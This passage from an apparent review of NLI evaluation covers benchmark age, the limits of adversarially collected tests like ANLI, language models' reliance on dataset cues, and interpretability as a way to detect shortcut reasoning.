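*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that fine-tuned Transformers and prompted LLMs remain well short of people at general inference, but the results it discusses include BERT's from 2019 and an F1 of 51.77 for Llama 2, a model from 2023. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested much newer models, but none from Anthropic or Google, and only GPT-4o, from 2024, from OpenAI. Their results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

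The third question applies to ANLI. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly on that test, whatever their general ability. Bowman therefore calls absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of capability. The LLMs' scores of 51% to 78%, like RoBERTa's earlier scores on ANLI, don't measure how often the models would fail on ordinary text, but comparing the LLMs with one another is still reasonable.

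However, a newer model's higher score on an old benchmark doesn't show that it has stopped using cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point out that understanding the sentence pair is enough to score well on MNLI but isn't required. Bowman's warning is a good reason not to assume that the old failures persist, but showing that they are gone requires a test that separates cue use from inference.

An alternative to writing new test items is to examine the model's internals. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability methods could find shortcut reasoning in an NLI model without anyone guessing the cue first, measure how much the model uses it, and then correct it. Correcting it may be the hardest step, because the parts of a model that support a shortcut may also support the right answer, as Bhaskar and colleagues found with BERT's attention heads.
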